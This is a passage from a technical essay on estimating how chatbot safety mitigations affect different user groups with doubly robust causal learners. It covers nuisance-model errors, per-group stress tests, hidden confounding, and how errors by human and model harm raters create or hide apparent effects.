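These rates apply only if the models keep improving as the sample grows, and a model of the wrong form eventually stops improving. If only the propensity model stops, the bias still goes to zero, but only as fast as the outcome models' errors do. If both kinds of model stop, the bias remains, and a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around a wrong value.

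Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, demonstrated this for average effects. In their simulations, the treatment and the outcome depended on four variables. When ordinary regressions had access to those variables, a doubly robust estimator using them had a bias of 0.3%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 96% of the time. In a harder scenario, the regressions could use only non-linear transformations of the variables. Estimates based on those regressions, or on model ensembles with similar components, had biases of 18–30%, and their intervals contained the true effect only 25–50% of the time. These figures are averages over samples of 200, 1,200 and 5,000 people. With 5,000 people, the estimates based on regressions still had a bias of nearly 30%, while those based on TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on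 millions of synthetic tables, had a bias of less than 2%.

Flexible models can fail by overfitting. With 200 people and no cross-fitting, TabPFN's intervals contained the true value only 66% of the time even in the easy scenario, apparently because its propensity model had memorised who was treated.

The confidence intervals are valid only if the product of the two models' typical errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate at which the standard error of an average shrinks. The product can shrink this fast even when each model's error shrinks fairly slowly, which is the main reason for combining machine learning with doubly robust estimators.

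Changing the estimator does not generally remove the limit set by the product of the nuisance models' errors. In *Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2024) assume that an analyst knows how accurate the nuisance models are but nothing about the shape of the true functions. They prove that, in the worst case, no estimator of the average effect can improve on the doubly robust one by more than a constant factor. In *It's Hard to Be Normal*, Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025) prove a similar limit for the partially linear model, which assumes the same effect for everyone. Their result applies when the unexplained variation in treatment is normally distributed. Neither result covers the CATE, and an analyst who knows something about the shape of the true functions can do better. Kennedy's specialised version of the R-learner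 can match the oracle's rate in some cases where the product in Theorem 2 is too large, but it assumes smooth functions and excludes most of the random forests that people use.

### How good average fit hides errors in a small group

Theorem 2 applies to one kind of user at a time. Only the models' errors among a group's own members affect that group's estimate, and an analyst who checks only the models' overall fit can easily miss these errors.

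In the running example, 5% of users take a drug that is dangerous to stop, and the stricter policy raises their harm rate to 28%. Suppose μ̂₁ predicts 12% for them, as it does for other ill users, and is exactly right for everyone else. Its mean squared prediction error is 0.0793, compared with 0.0780 for a perfect model. Nobody choosing between models would worry about a 1.6% difference, yet the prediction for this group is 16 percentage points too low.

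If half of all users got the policy but only 30% of this group did, and the propensity model also missed this difference, the bias for the group is (0.3 − 0.5) × 0.16 / 0.5 = −0.064. The DR-learner then estimates an effect of 11.6 points instead of 18. The error shifts the estimated average effect over all users by only 0.3 points, so a plausible average does not show that the group's estimate is accurate.

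The remedy is to check the fit separately in each group that the analysis will report. The analyst compares the average cross-fitted prediction of harm with the observed harm rate in each arm, and the average π̂ with the share of the group that got the mitigation. The check is less sensitive in small groups. Among 10,000 users, the drug takers would number 500, of whom 150 got the policy, and the observed harm rate among those 150 would have a standard error of 3.7 points. The check would catch an error of 16 points but could easily miss one of 5.

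### What simulations show

In a randomised trial, wrong outcome models increase the variance of φ at a given x by

π(1 − π) × [(μ₁ − μ̂₁)/π + (μ₀ − μ̂₀)/(1 − π)]².

For the ill users, predicting 10% instead of 16% for the policy arm adds 0.8% to the variance if half of them get the policy, and 2.5% if 5% do. So in a trial, a mediocre outcome model increases the variance very little.

Klippert, Friedrich and Pauly (2026) simulated such trials for patients at risk of two kinds of event, such as death from cancer and death from another cause, in *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings*. They trained each learner on 5,000 patients with 25 characteristics and repeated each setting 100 times. Some learners predicted risk with Cox regression, a standard model for the time until an event. When the simulated risks violated that model's assumptions,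 T-learners built on it did worse than T-learners built on random forests. The DR-learner's accuracy hardly depended on the risk model if its second stage was an elastic net, a linear regression with penalties that shrink its coefficients.

But the same DR-learners often estimated an identical effect for everyone when the true effects followed a complicated pattern. A learner that does this can't identify the group that a mitigation harms, even though a bad outcome model doesn't distort its estimates.

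In another setting, the chance of treatment depended on products and squares of the characteristics, which the logistic regression used for the propensity score could not represent. Most learners' accuracy barely changed, but the one that relied on weighting alone, with a random forest as its second stage, became much less accurate.

Kennedy added a controlled amount of noise to the true propensity scores in 500 simulations of 2,000 people each, using the jagged outcome curve and zero effect from the earlier demonstration. The DR-learner had much less error than the T-learner, and the X-learner was in between. As the noise shrank, the DR-learner's error approached the oracle's. In a harder test, 50 of 500 characteristics influenced both treatment and outcome. The DR-learner was again closer to the oracle than the other two, but all the errors were larger. The true effect was zero for everyone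 in both tests, which favours learners that can smooth the effect heavily, so neither test shows how well the learners find real differences.

#### Deliberately crude models

In *Rank-Learner*, Arno, Frauen and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened the nuisance models by replacing neural networks with linear models in a simulation where the true relationships were curved. They used 250 people to fit the nuisance models and another 250 for the second stage, then scored how well each learner ranked people by effect. A perfect ranking would score 1.40. The T-learner's score fell from 0.96 to 0.76, and the DR-learner's from 1.16 to 1.09. The DR-learner's drop was smaller than its variation between the five runs.

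A ranking score doesn't change if every estimated effect is doubled, so it would not have shown some of the errors in the table above. The DR-learner's advantage also depended on sample size. With the original neural networks and 100 people for each stage, the DR-learner ranked people slightly worse than the T-learner, with a score of 0.80 against 0.88. With 2,000 people for each stage, both scored 1.36.

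Garriga, Mesinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments*, damaged one kind of nuisance model at a time in their doubly robust learner. The learner uses models of survival as its outcome models, and models of the chances of treatment and of patients dropping out of the data as its propensity model. They took the first 24 hours of real records from 6,000 intensive-care patients and simulated everything afterwards, including repeated treatment decisions, survival and dropout.

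| What they damaged | Learner relying on those models alone | Doubly robust learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment and dropout chances, replaced by overall rates | Error grew 5 to 12 times | No increase over two treatment decisions; doubled over three decisions and the longest follow-up |
| Predicted survival under treatment, lowered by 10 points | Error doubled | No increase |
| Both | Not applicable | Error rose in every setting |

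Double robustness predicts this pattern, except for the doubling at the longest follow-up. That doubling probably occurred because the survival models were less accurate there. The treatment and dropout models were also poor, so both factors in the product of errors that determines the bias would have been large.

Even with undamaged models, the doubly robust learner's typical error was 4.6 to 5.5 percentage points of survival, depending on the setting. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5.0 to 5.9 points across patients, so assigning every patient the true average effect would have been nearly as accurate. Garriga and colleagues also found that 59–76% of the learner's advantage over methods using only survival models came from getting the average effect right. The correction in φ therefore improved the estimated average effect more than the estimated differences between patients,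 which matter more to an operator looking for a harmed group.

#### Few treated users

The DR-learner can also fail badly when nobody has deliberately introduced errors into its models. When Klippert and colleagues randomly assigned only 8% of patients to treatment, DR-learners built on Cox regression sometimes produced errors up to 3.5 × 10⁶⁰ times the spread of the true effects. About 400 of the 5,000 training patients were treated, and cross-fitting in two halves left about 200 of them to fit each treated-arm model, which used 25 characteristics. Some of the fitted models were so unstable that they predicted risks far outside the 0 to 1 range.

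The X-learners that combined Cox regression with an elastic net were the most accurate in this setting, and only slightly less accurate than with an even split. But the breakdown came more from the Cox models than from the doubly robust method. A DR-learner that used survival forests, a form of random forest, had errors about as large as those of the best X-learners, though it ranked patients less reliably. X-learners with random forests in their second stage did poorly.

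This failure happened even though treatment was random and a logistic regression could represent the constant propensity score. Even with the true π, a few absurd outcome predictions can give φ an enormous variance. If the outcome is binary (harmed or not harmed), an operator can prevent the extreme version of this failure by using a method whose predictions stay between 0 and 1. Cross-fitting with five parts instead of two would also help, because each model would then have about 320 treated users instead of 200.

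### A stress test for each group

An analyst can deliberately make either the propensity model or the outcome models worse to see how much a group's estimate depends on them, which also tests whichever was left unchanged. If the propensity model is right for a group, shifting the outcome predictions should not move the group's average φ. If the outcome models are right, changing the weights should not move it.

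1. Compute φ for every user with the cross-fitted models, and record each group's average and standard error.
2. Lower every prediction of μ̂₁ by 3 points, recompute φ with the same π̂ and the same split of the data, and record how far each group's average moves. Restore μ̂₁ and do the same with μ̂₀.
3. Restore the outcome models and halve the weights on treated users' prediction errors, as if π̂ were twice as large. Restore those weights and do the same for untreated users.
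4. Refit the propensity model and each outcome model in turn with a cruder method, such as a regression on two or three characteristics, and compare the group averages again. Then make them all cruder at once.

In this hypothetical example of steps 2 and 3 for the treated arm, ill users get the policy 15% of the time, and its true effect on them is 6 points. A wrong propensity model gives 5% instead of 15%, and a wrong μ̂₁ predicts 10% instead of 16%.

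| Models at the start | Original estimate | μ̂₁ lowered by 3 points | Treated weights halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All right | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Propensity model wrong | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| μ̂₁ wrong | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 18 | 24 | 9 |

In the middle two rows, the original estimate is correct but moves under one of the changes. If the estimate moves, a model is wrong for the group, and the estimate then depends on the other model being right. If it moves under both changes, the analyst should not trust it until at least one of the models has improved.

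As a shortcut for step 2, the analyst can calculate the average of A/π̂ in each group and check that it is close to 1, because lowering μ̂₁ by c moves a group's estimate by c × (that average − 1). The average won't be exactly 1, because of chance. Among 500 users with a propensity score of 0.05, its standard error is about 0.2, so a 3-point shift in μ̂₁ would typically move the estimate by about 0.6 points even if every model were right.

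In a randomised trial, a much larger movement suggests a fault in the assignment or the logs. If π is constant, the analyst can also drop the outcome models and use weighting alone, which, as Sechidis and colleagues point out, gives the plain difference between the arms' average outcomes. If a group's doubly robust estimate is far from that difference, the outcome models or the code need checking.

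### Errors that better models cannot fix

An estimate can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. A quarter of the ill users take the drug that is dangerous to stop. The policy raises harm from 10% to 28% among them, and from 10% to 12% among the other ill users. Suppose the policy was rolled out without randomisation, 80% of the drug takers and 40% of the other ill users got it, and the operator has no record of who takes the drug.

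Half of the ill users then have the policy, and 40% of those take the drug. The harm rate among ill users with the policy is 0.4 × 28% + 0.6 × 12% = 18.4%, compared with 10% for ill users under the old policy. The estimate is therefore 8.4 points instead of 6, even if both nuisance models correctly predict that half of the ill users get the policy and that 18.4% of those who get it come to harm. The bias formula gives zero, the stress test finds no error, and more data would only make the operator more confident in the estimate of 8.4.

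This is hidden confounding, which violates the assumption of no unmeasured common causes. The bias formula and Theorem 2 measure how far an estimate is from μ₁ − μ₀, the difference in recorded harm between similar-looking users. Kennedy notes that the theory holds whether or not the causal assumptions do, so it can't guarantee that this difference is the mitigation's effect. If the operator had recorded drug use but left it out of the models, the same 2.4 points would count as nuisance error, and better models could remove them. The operator could also expose the problem by running the stress test separately on drug takers, whose average A/π̂ would be 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6.

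No learner corrects for hidden confounding. An analyst can, however, calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, or look for something that influenced who got the mitigation and could affect harm only through the mitigation, such as a randomised invitation.

Lost assignment records can cause a similar bias even in a randomised trial. Suppose each arm has 100 ill users, of whom 16 are harmed under the stricter policy and 10 under the old one, so the true effect is 6 percentage points. Half of the harmed users in each arm then ask the operator to delete their accounts, which erases the record of their arm but not the report of harm. Among users with complete records, 8 of 92 were harmed under the stricter policy and 5 of 95 under the old one, which gives an estimated effect of 3.4 points.

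Sundberg, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who to Treat When Treatment is Missing*, found that estimators with the wrong assumption about why records are missing stay biased at any sample size. Their method keeps the users whose arm is unknown and uses each user's characteristics and outcome to estimate the chance that they were in each arm. In the example, 8 of the 13 harmed users with complete records had the stricter policy. Applying that share to all 26 harmed users gives 16 under the stricter policy and 10 under the old one, which recovers the effect of 6 points. The method works only if, among users with the same characteristics and outcome, a record is equally likely to be lost in either arm.

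## How errors in harm ratings create or hide group differences

Even an operator who knows exactly which users got a mitigation can misestimate its effect by recording the wrong outcome. Some harms leave an objective record, such as a hospital visit, but most don't. The operator therefore usually analyses rated harm, which is a person's or language model's judgement of whether a conversation was harmful. Every learner described so far then estimates the mitigation's effect on the rating, which may differ from its effect on users.

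Double robustness doesn't protect against rating errors, because it deals with errors in how the nuisance models predict the recorded outcome, and here the recorded outcome is itself wrong. If raters overlook half of all harm to teenagers, an outcome model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reproduce those oversights. Random assignment doesn't help either, because the errors happen after assignment. As with hidden confounding, the stress test can't detect the problem and a larger trial can't fix it.

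### The misclassification formula

Let p be the true harm rate among some kind of user in one arm. Raters can make two errors. The false-positive rate, a, is the share of harmless conversations that they rate harmful. The false-negative rate, b, is the share of harmful conversations that they rate harmless. Raters therefore flag a share 1 − b of the harmful conversations and a share a of the harmless ones, and the observed harm rate is

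(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p.

With a = 2%, b = 10% and a true rate of 10%, the observed rate is 10.8%. Raters miss 1 percentage point of real harm and add 1.8 points of false alarms, so the errors mostly cancel and the observed rate is close to the true one.

If a and b are the same in both arms, subtracting one arm's observed rate from the other's removes the first term and leaves

rated effect = (1 − a − b) × true effect.

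The effect is multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is 0.88 here. It keeps its sign as long as a + b is below 1, that is, as long as raters flag harmful conversations more often than harmless ones.

False alarms matter most when harm is rare. At a true rate of 1%, the same raters flag 2.88% of conversations, and more than two thirds of those are harmless. A mitigation that cuts the true rate by 30%, to 0.7%, lowers the observed rate by only 9%, to 2.62%. With one rated conversation per user, a trial would need about 126,000 users to detect the mitigation's effect, compared with 34,500 if the ratings were perfect.

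### Equal effects that look unequal

Suppose a mitigation lowers the harm rate from 10% to 6% in each of two groups. Raters have a false-positive rate of 2% in both groups, but they catch 90% of harms in group A and only 50% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True harm, without and with the mitigation | 10%, 6% | 10%, 6% |
| Rated harm, without and with the mitigation | 10.8%, 7.3% | 6.8%, 4.9% |
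| True effect, in points | −4 | −4 |
| Rated effect, in points | −3.5 | −1.9 |

The mitigation appears to work nearly twice as well in group A. A learner estimating the CATE would detect this false difference as easily as a real one, and the same would happen with any characteristic that affects how well raters understand a conversation, such as dialect or age. The same errors can hide a real difference. If the mitigation instead lowered harm in group B from 10% to 2.7%, its rated effect there would be −3.5 points, the same as in group A.

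Missed harms distort proportional effects less than effects in percentage points. The rated harm rate falls by 33% in group A and 28% in group B, while the true rate falls by 40% in both. Without false alarms, the rated rate would also fall by 40% in both groups, because missing half the harms in both arms halves both rates and leaves their ratio unchanged. If the effect differs between groups in percentage points but not in proportion, rating error is therefore one possible explanation, along with a real difference in the groups' risks.

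Harm ratings may be less accurate in some languages than in others. Government institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using a third model as the judge and people to check its verdicts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. These percentages combine false positives and false negatives, so an operator can't put them into the formula, and most languages had few annotators, who also made mistakes. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a judge has the same error rates for Japanese and English speakers. The Cantonese annotators found that the judge wrongly accepted responses that encouraged a malicious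 idea but gave no detailed steps.

### Raters who treat refusals as safe

Errors that differ between arms are more dangerous, because they can reverse an effect. With subscripts for the arms, the rated effect is

(a₁ − a₀) + (1 − a₁ − b₁)p₁ − (1 − a₀ − b₀)p₀.

In the medication trial, the stricter policy harms ill users by withholding answers. A rater who sees a polite refusal may well mark the conversation safe. Suppose raters catch 90% of harms under the old policy but only 50% under the stricter one, with a 2% false positive rate in both arms.

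| Users | True effect | Rated harm, old policy | Rated harm, stricter policy | Rated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term illness | +6 points | 10.8% | 9.7% | −1.1 points |
| No long-term illness | −3 points | 10.8% | 5.4% | −5.4 points |
| Everyone | −1.2 points | 10.8% | 6.2% | −4.6 points |

The policy now seems to help both groups, and its average benefit appears almost four times its true size. For the ill users, the estimated effect has the wrong sign whenever raters catch fewer than 57% of the harms under the stricter policy.

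Differential rating error, meaning error whose rate differs between arms or groups, can also produce group differences when the mitigation does nothing and raters are equally good in every group. If the harm rate p is the same in both arms and only the miss rate b differs, the rated effect is −(b₁ − b₀)p, which is proportional to risk. In the earlier example of a useless filter, the harm rate is 20% among ill users and 5% among healthy ones. If raters catch 90% of harms without the filter and 50% with it, the filter appears to cut harm by 8 percentage points among ill users and 2 points among healthy ones. An operator hopes to see the users at greatest risk benefit most, and so is less likely to question this result.

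### Evidence that treatment can change measurement error

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, using a separate pair of error rates for each arm. Their main real-world example comes from an audit of an algorithm that recommended patients for a programme of extra medical care, using the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. They reanalysed the published data, measuring need by the number of active chronic conditions. They counted a patient as high-cost or high-need if the patient was above the 55th percentile on that measure.

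| Patients | Number | False-positive rate of cost | False-negative rate of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

The paper attributes this to doctors watching enrolled patients more closely, which raises costs even when need is the same. In the formula, the factor 1 − a − b is almost equal in the two groups, at 0.24 and 0.23, but the false-positive rates differ by 27 percentage points. A programme with no effect on need would therefore appear to raise it by 26 to 27 points, whatever the true level of need. An operator could run into the same problem if its mitigation sent more conversations to human review, because reviewers would find harms that nobody noticed in the other arm.

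The enrolment figures are only suggestive evidence. Doctors did not enrol patients at random, so unrecorded differences between patients may explain part of the gap. The published data are also a synthetic copy of the real records, made to protect privacy. However, the gap persisted when Guerdan and colleagues repeated the copying step.

They then tested learners on simulated data, adding errors only to the untreated arm, and used each model to predict who would have the outcome without treatment. When the records missed 40% of cases and contained no false alarms, a model fitted to the recorded outcomes, as in a T-learner, was right 51% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained on the true outcomes. The T-learner's model stopped improving by about 50,000 observations, because more data only made it fit the faulty records more closely.

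With 20% errors in each direction it did much better, at 75%. Equal error rates don't change yes-or-no predictions, because they don't move a prediction across the 50% line, but the same errors in both arms would still shrink every treatment effect by 40%.

In data from two real studies, one of health insurance in Oregon and one of job training, they again altered outcomes in the untreated arm. The T-learner's estimate of the average effect was very sensitive to these errors. A learner corrected using the true error rates did about as well as one trained on the true outcomes, but inferring those rates from the recorded data was unreliable. One method assumes that some people are certain to have the outcome and counts any shortfall in their recorded rate as missed cases. This assumption failed in the Oregon data, where the highest predicted risk was about 85%. It would fail much worse for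 a chatbot operator, since hardly any kind of user is certain to come to harm. The operator therefore has to measure the error rates by checking ratings, which the next section covers.

### Blinding

Blinding means hiding from raters which arm a conversation came from, so that a rater who expects the new policy to work does not rate its conversations too leniently. Removing the labels is not enough if one team rates the old-policy conversations in January and another rates the new-policy conversations in March, because the arms then have different raters. The operator should mix both arms in every rater's queue and give all raters the same instructions.

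*PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to requests that would shift power, checked its model judge against blind human labels. Five annotators labelled 60 transcripts without knowing the model, the type of request or the judge's verdict, and they saw exactly the text that the judge saw. This made their labels a fair check on the judge, although the sample was small.

Raters can see refusals even when they don't know which arm a user is in, and a stricter policy produces more refusals. Suppose these blind raters apply the same rule to every user, and catch 90% of harms that follow an answer and 30% of harms that follow a refusal. Under the old policy, every harmed user got an answer, so raters catch 90% of the harms. Under the stricter policy, two thirds of the harmed users got a refusal, so raters catch 1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 30% = 50%. These overall rates, 90% and 50%, are the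 ones that made harm to ill users look like a benefit.

Adding raters can make this worse. When three raters work independently and the majority decides, the vote misses even more of the harms that each rater usually misses. The majority catches 97% of harms that each rater would catch 90% of the time, but only 22% of harms that each would catch 30% of the time.

Raters find it much easier to recognise a refusal than to judge how much it harmed the user. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, a 2026 study of court translation and summarisation, used three model judges. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a response was a refusal, with a kappa of about 0.98 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Their scores for whether a model had sanitised the material were too inconsistent to use, and they agreed only coarsely on quality.

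Judges can disagree even on whether a response is a refusal. In *PowerBench*, two judges disagreed on 151 of 2,880 responses (5.2%). In 133 of these cases, only the judge that the benchmark adopted had called the response a refusal. Because the disagreements ran mostly one way, switching to the other judge would lower the overall refusal rate by about 4 percentage points, which is as large as many of the effects an operator might want to measure.

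The rating categories also affect which harms are counted. Al Hasan and Biswas had judges sort responses into three categories, then merged these into "safe" and "unsafe" for the main analysis because judges agreed more on borderline cases that way. A two-way label misses harm from a refusal unless raters are instructed to count it as unsafe. An operator testing a refusal policy should have raters score omission harm separately from commission harm, as Gringras's medical benchmark does. Raters are closer to blind when they judge harm from the user's later messages with the chatbot's replies removed, but this works only if users return and describe what happened.

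### One-sided errors in model judges

Language models rate far more conversations than people can, so a consistent error in a model judge affects the whole trial. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) show how a small change to the instructions can produce such an error. Their judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. Its prompt included four worked examples with verdicts. The researchers changed only these examples and kept the same 200 answers. Two annotators, with another model breaking ties, accepted 113 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

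| Verdicts in the judge's examples | Answers the judge accepted | Wrongly accepted, of 87 | Wrongly rejected, of 113 | 1 − a − b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.36 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.17 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.30 |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.18 |

In the last column, "accept" counts as a rating of safe. When most of its examples were labelled "accept", the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above that of the human consensus, and 19.5 points above it on a second collection of videos. Examples mostly labelled "reject" produced no comparable drop. Ahmad and colleagues suggest the judge already leaned towards accepting, so examples skewed the same way pushed it much further. They tested only one set of examples for each skew, and the mostly "accept" set also had a different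 mix of questions, so the size of the asymmetry is uncertain.

If an operator changed its judge's examples between rating one arm and rating the other, it could produce an apparent effect larger than any in the medication trial. In the balanced rows of the table, the judge's acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the human consensus, but only because frequent errors in both directions cancelled out. With those error rates in both arms, a trial would measure 17% or 30% of the true effect. Matching the average human rating is therefore poor evidence that a judge can measure a mitigation's effect.

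Some judge errors make a mitigation look better than it is. In the ten-language test, Vij and colleagues found that judges and people disagreed most often over responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge often accepted. In one case, a user asked whether a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator thought it encouraged the test. A safety fine-tune that only taught a model to add such warnings could therefore look effective. If the true harm rate stayed at 10% and the judge went from missing 10% of harms to missing 40%, with a 2% false positive rate throughout, rated harm would fall from 10.8% to 7.8%.

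Other errors could make a refusal policy look worse than it is. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites evidence that model judges prefer longer responses regardless of quality, and refusals are often short. It also cites studies in which judges avoided the ends of a rating scale. If an operator counts only the top score as harm, a judge that rarely gives that score will miss many cases of harm. The net direction of these biases is hard to predict without checking the judge on the operator's own conversations.

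A better model may not solve the problem. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 types of bias and found severe ones in most judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer judges may do better, but an operator has to check this for the harm and user groups in its trial.

Giving the judge better information can make its ratings more accurate. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges used a five-point scale to score answers that the researchers already knew to be correct or incorrect. Without a reference answer, the judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. When they were shown the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, a gap of 3.30. A doctor's description of what the patient needed to know would similarly help a judge rate refusals of medication questions, because the judge could see what the refusal left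 out.

### Who rates what as harmful

Human raters also disagree, partly along demographic lines. Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation, too few to tell how groups of raters differ. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 chatbot conversations and kept the ratings of 104. How much raters within each racial group appeared to agree with one another depended on the statistic. Latine raters agreed most by a standard reliability measure, while White raters agreed most by two others.

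In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity for DIVE, a dataset of images made from text prompts. They collected 20 to 30 ratings for each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs. Overall reliability was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives the probability that a rater from the first group assigned a higher harm score than a rater from the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

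| Groups compared | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women over men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black over White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z over Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These gaps are modest, and ordinary content would probably divide people less, because the researchers chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed. The gaps shrank when the question was about harm to others, so the wording of the question affects how much the choice of raters matters.

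*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments from these raters. Raters saw more harm to others than to themselves, and the instructions influenced what they flagged. They also complained of harm from distorted or badly made images. Several noted that the red paint covering a sleeping man in one image could be mistaken for blood. If clumsy writing has a similar effect on people who rate chatbot replies, fine-tuning that makes replies more awkward could raise harm ratings without making anyone less safe.

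Demographics explain only a little of the variation between raters. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed eight safety datasets in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* and found that adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the unexplained variance between raters by about 5% on average. Adding the cultural region of the rater's country instead reduced it by about the same amount. They cite earlier studies in which individual rating habits or moral values predicted safety labels better than demographics did. A demographically balanced panel may therefore still produce unbalanced ratings, especially if it is small.

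Differences in raters' strictness can distort a trial even when raters work blind. Suppose raters' flag rates for the same conversations have a standard deviation of 5 points, and ten raters split the work, with five reading each arm. The choice of raters alone then gives the difference between arms a standard error of 5 × √(2/5) = 3.2 points, however many conversations each person reads. If every rater reads equal shares of both arms, the differences in their general strictness cancel. Raters should also split the work this way within each user group, because one strict rater who reads most of one arm's conversations from a small group can create a false effect in that group.

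An operator short of raters might ask a language model to answer as members of a particular group would, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Saakyan and colleagues tried this with four models, and in the dataset with the widest cultural coverage none consistently beat a rule that called everything unsafe. The models were more useful for finding items on which groups were likely to disagree, which the operator could then send to human raters. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people answer questions. The best scored 40.8 out of 100, where 0 means no better than guessing that every answer is equally popular. Models did particularly poorly at predicting the answers of specific demographic groups. Larger models did better, so newer ones may have improved, but the operator would need to check this against real raters.

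### Error or a real difference in what counts as harm

The misclassification formula assumes that each conversation is either harmful or not and that raters sometimes mislabel it. On this view, when raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The goal is then to estimate the mitigation's effect on true harm, and the operator should reduce disagreement with better instructions, better-informed raters and expert checks.

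The rival view is that people can disagree about harm without anyone being mistaken. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately describe differences between raters as diversity and avoid calling them bias. If they are right, there is no single p to recover. The operator has to say whose judgement defines the outcome and estimate

τᵣ(x) = E[Rᵣ(1) − Rᵣ(0) | X = x],

where Rᵣ is the share of raters of kind r who would judge the user's conversation harmful, with the mitigation or without it. A policy can then have several correct effects on the same users, one for each kind of rater.

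Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, make a related distinction between defining the true severity of a harm by written guidelines, which trained raters apply, and defining it by the collective judgement of a crowd. They also point out that raters may use the same scale differently, for instance by choosing only its ends. A one-point fall in the average score may therefore mean different things in two groups of raters, and the same perceived improvement may lower their scores by different amounts.

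Which view fits depends on the harm. If a patient has a seizure after stopping a tranquilliser, a panel that rates the conversation safe is wrong, whatever its members believe. If a filter leaves up a joke about someone's religion, much of the harm is the offence to members of that religion, and outsiders who find the joke harmless don't prove them wrong. Many rated harms fall in between. Even researchers who treat disagreement as diversity accept that some of it is error. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

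How an operator should handle a split vote depends on whether they see disagreement as error or as a real difference. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four cultural groups and found that in most of the datasets they could check, roughly 10% of items were likely to seem unsafe to a majority in exactly one group. The share fell to about 3% when they required stronger evidence. In one example, all five raters from one group considered an angry comment about the Catholic Church harmful, but none of the eight from another group did. An operator who sees this as error would ask which raters had misread the comment, while one who sees a real difference would report both results, because a majority vote would erase the view of whichever group had fewer raters.

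Suppose a filter lowers the share of conversations that raters judge harmful, by 8 percentage points for raters from group G and by 2 for other raters.

| Users | Effect as rated by group G | Effect as rated by others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group G | −8 points | −2 points |
| Others | −8 points | −2 points |

The filter has the same effect on both groups of users by either set of raters' standard. But operators often give a group's conversations to raters from the same group, because those raters know its language and customs. If this operator did so, it would see only the −8 in the first row and the −2 in the second, and would report that the filter works four times as well for group G. To find out whether the users or the raters account for the gap, the operator needs both sets of raters to rate a random sample of conversations from both groups of users.

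## Correcting the estimates with an audit sample

Few operators can pay people to rate every conversation in a trial. An operator can instead have a cheap model judge rate every conversation and have people carefully rate a random subset, the audit sample. The analyst cannot detect the judge's errors from its ratings alone, but can measure them by comparing its ratings with the human ratings in the audit sample. The analyst then uses the difference to correct the estimate.

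### The corrected outcome

Let Y now be the rating that a careful human would give a conversation, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, whether or not anyone actually rates it. S is the judge's score. R is 1 if the conversation is in the audit and 0 if not, and ρ is the probability of an audit. The operator chooses ρ and can vary it by arm, group and score. Finally, m is a prediction of Y from the user's characteristics, the arm and S. It can be the judge's verdict itself or a model fitted to audited conversations. The analyst replaces Y with

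Ỹ = m + (R/ρ) × (Y − m).

For an unaudited conversation, Ỹ is just the prediction. With ρ = 0.1, an audited conversation gets the prediction plus ten times the prediction's error, because it stands for ten similar conversations. R/ρ averages 1, so Ỹ averages Y, however bad m is. The analyst then puts Ỹ into the doubly robust pseudo-outcome:

φ̃ = μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + [(A − π(X)) / (π(X)(1 − π(X)))] × (Ỹ − μ̂_A(X)).

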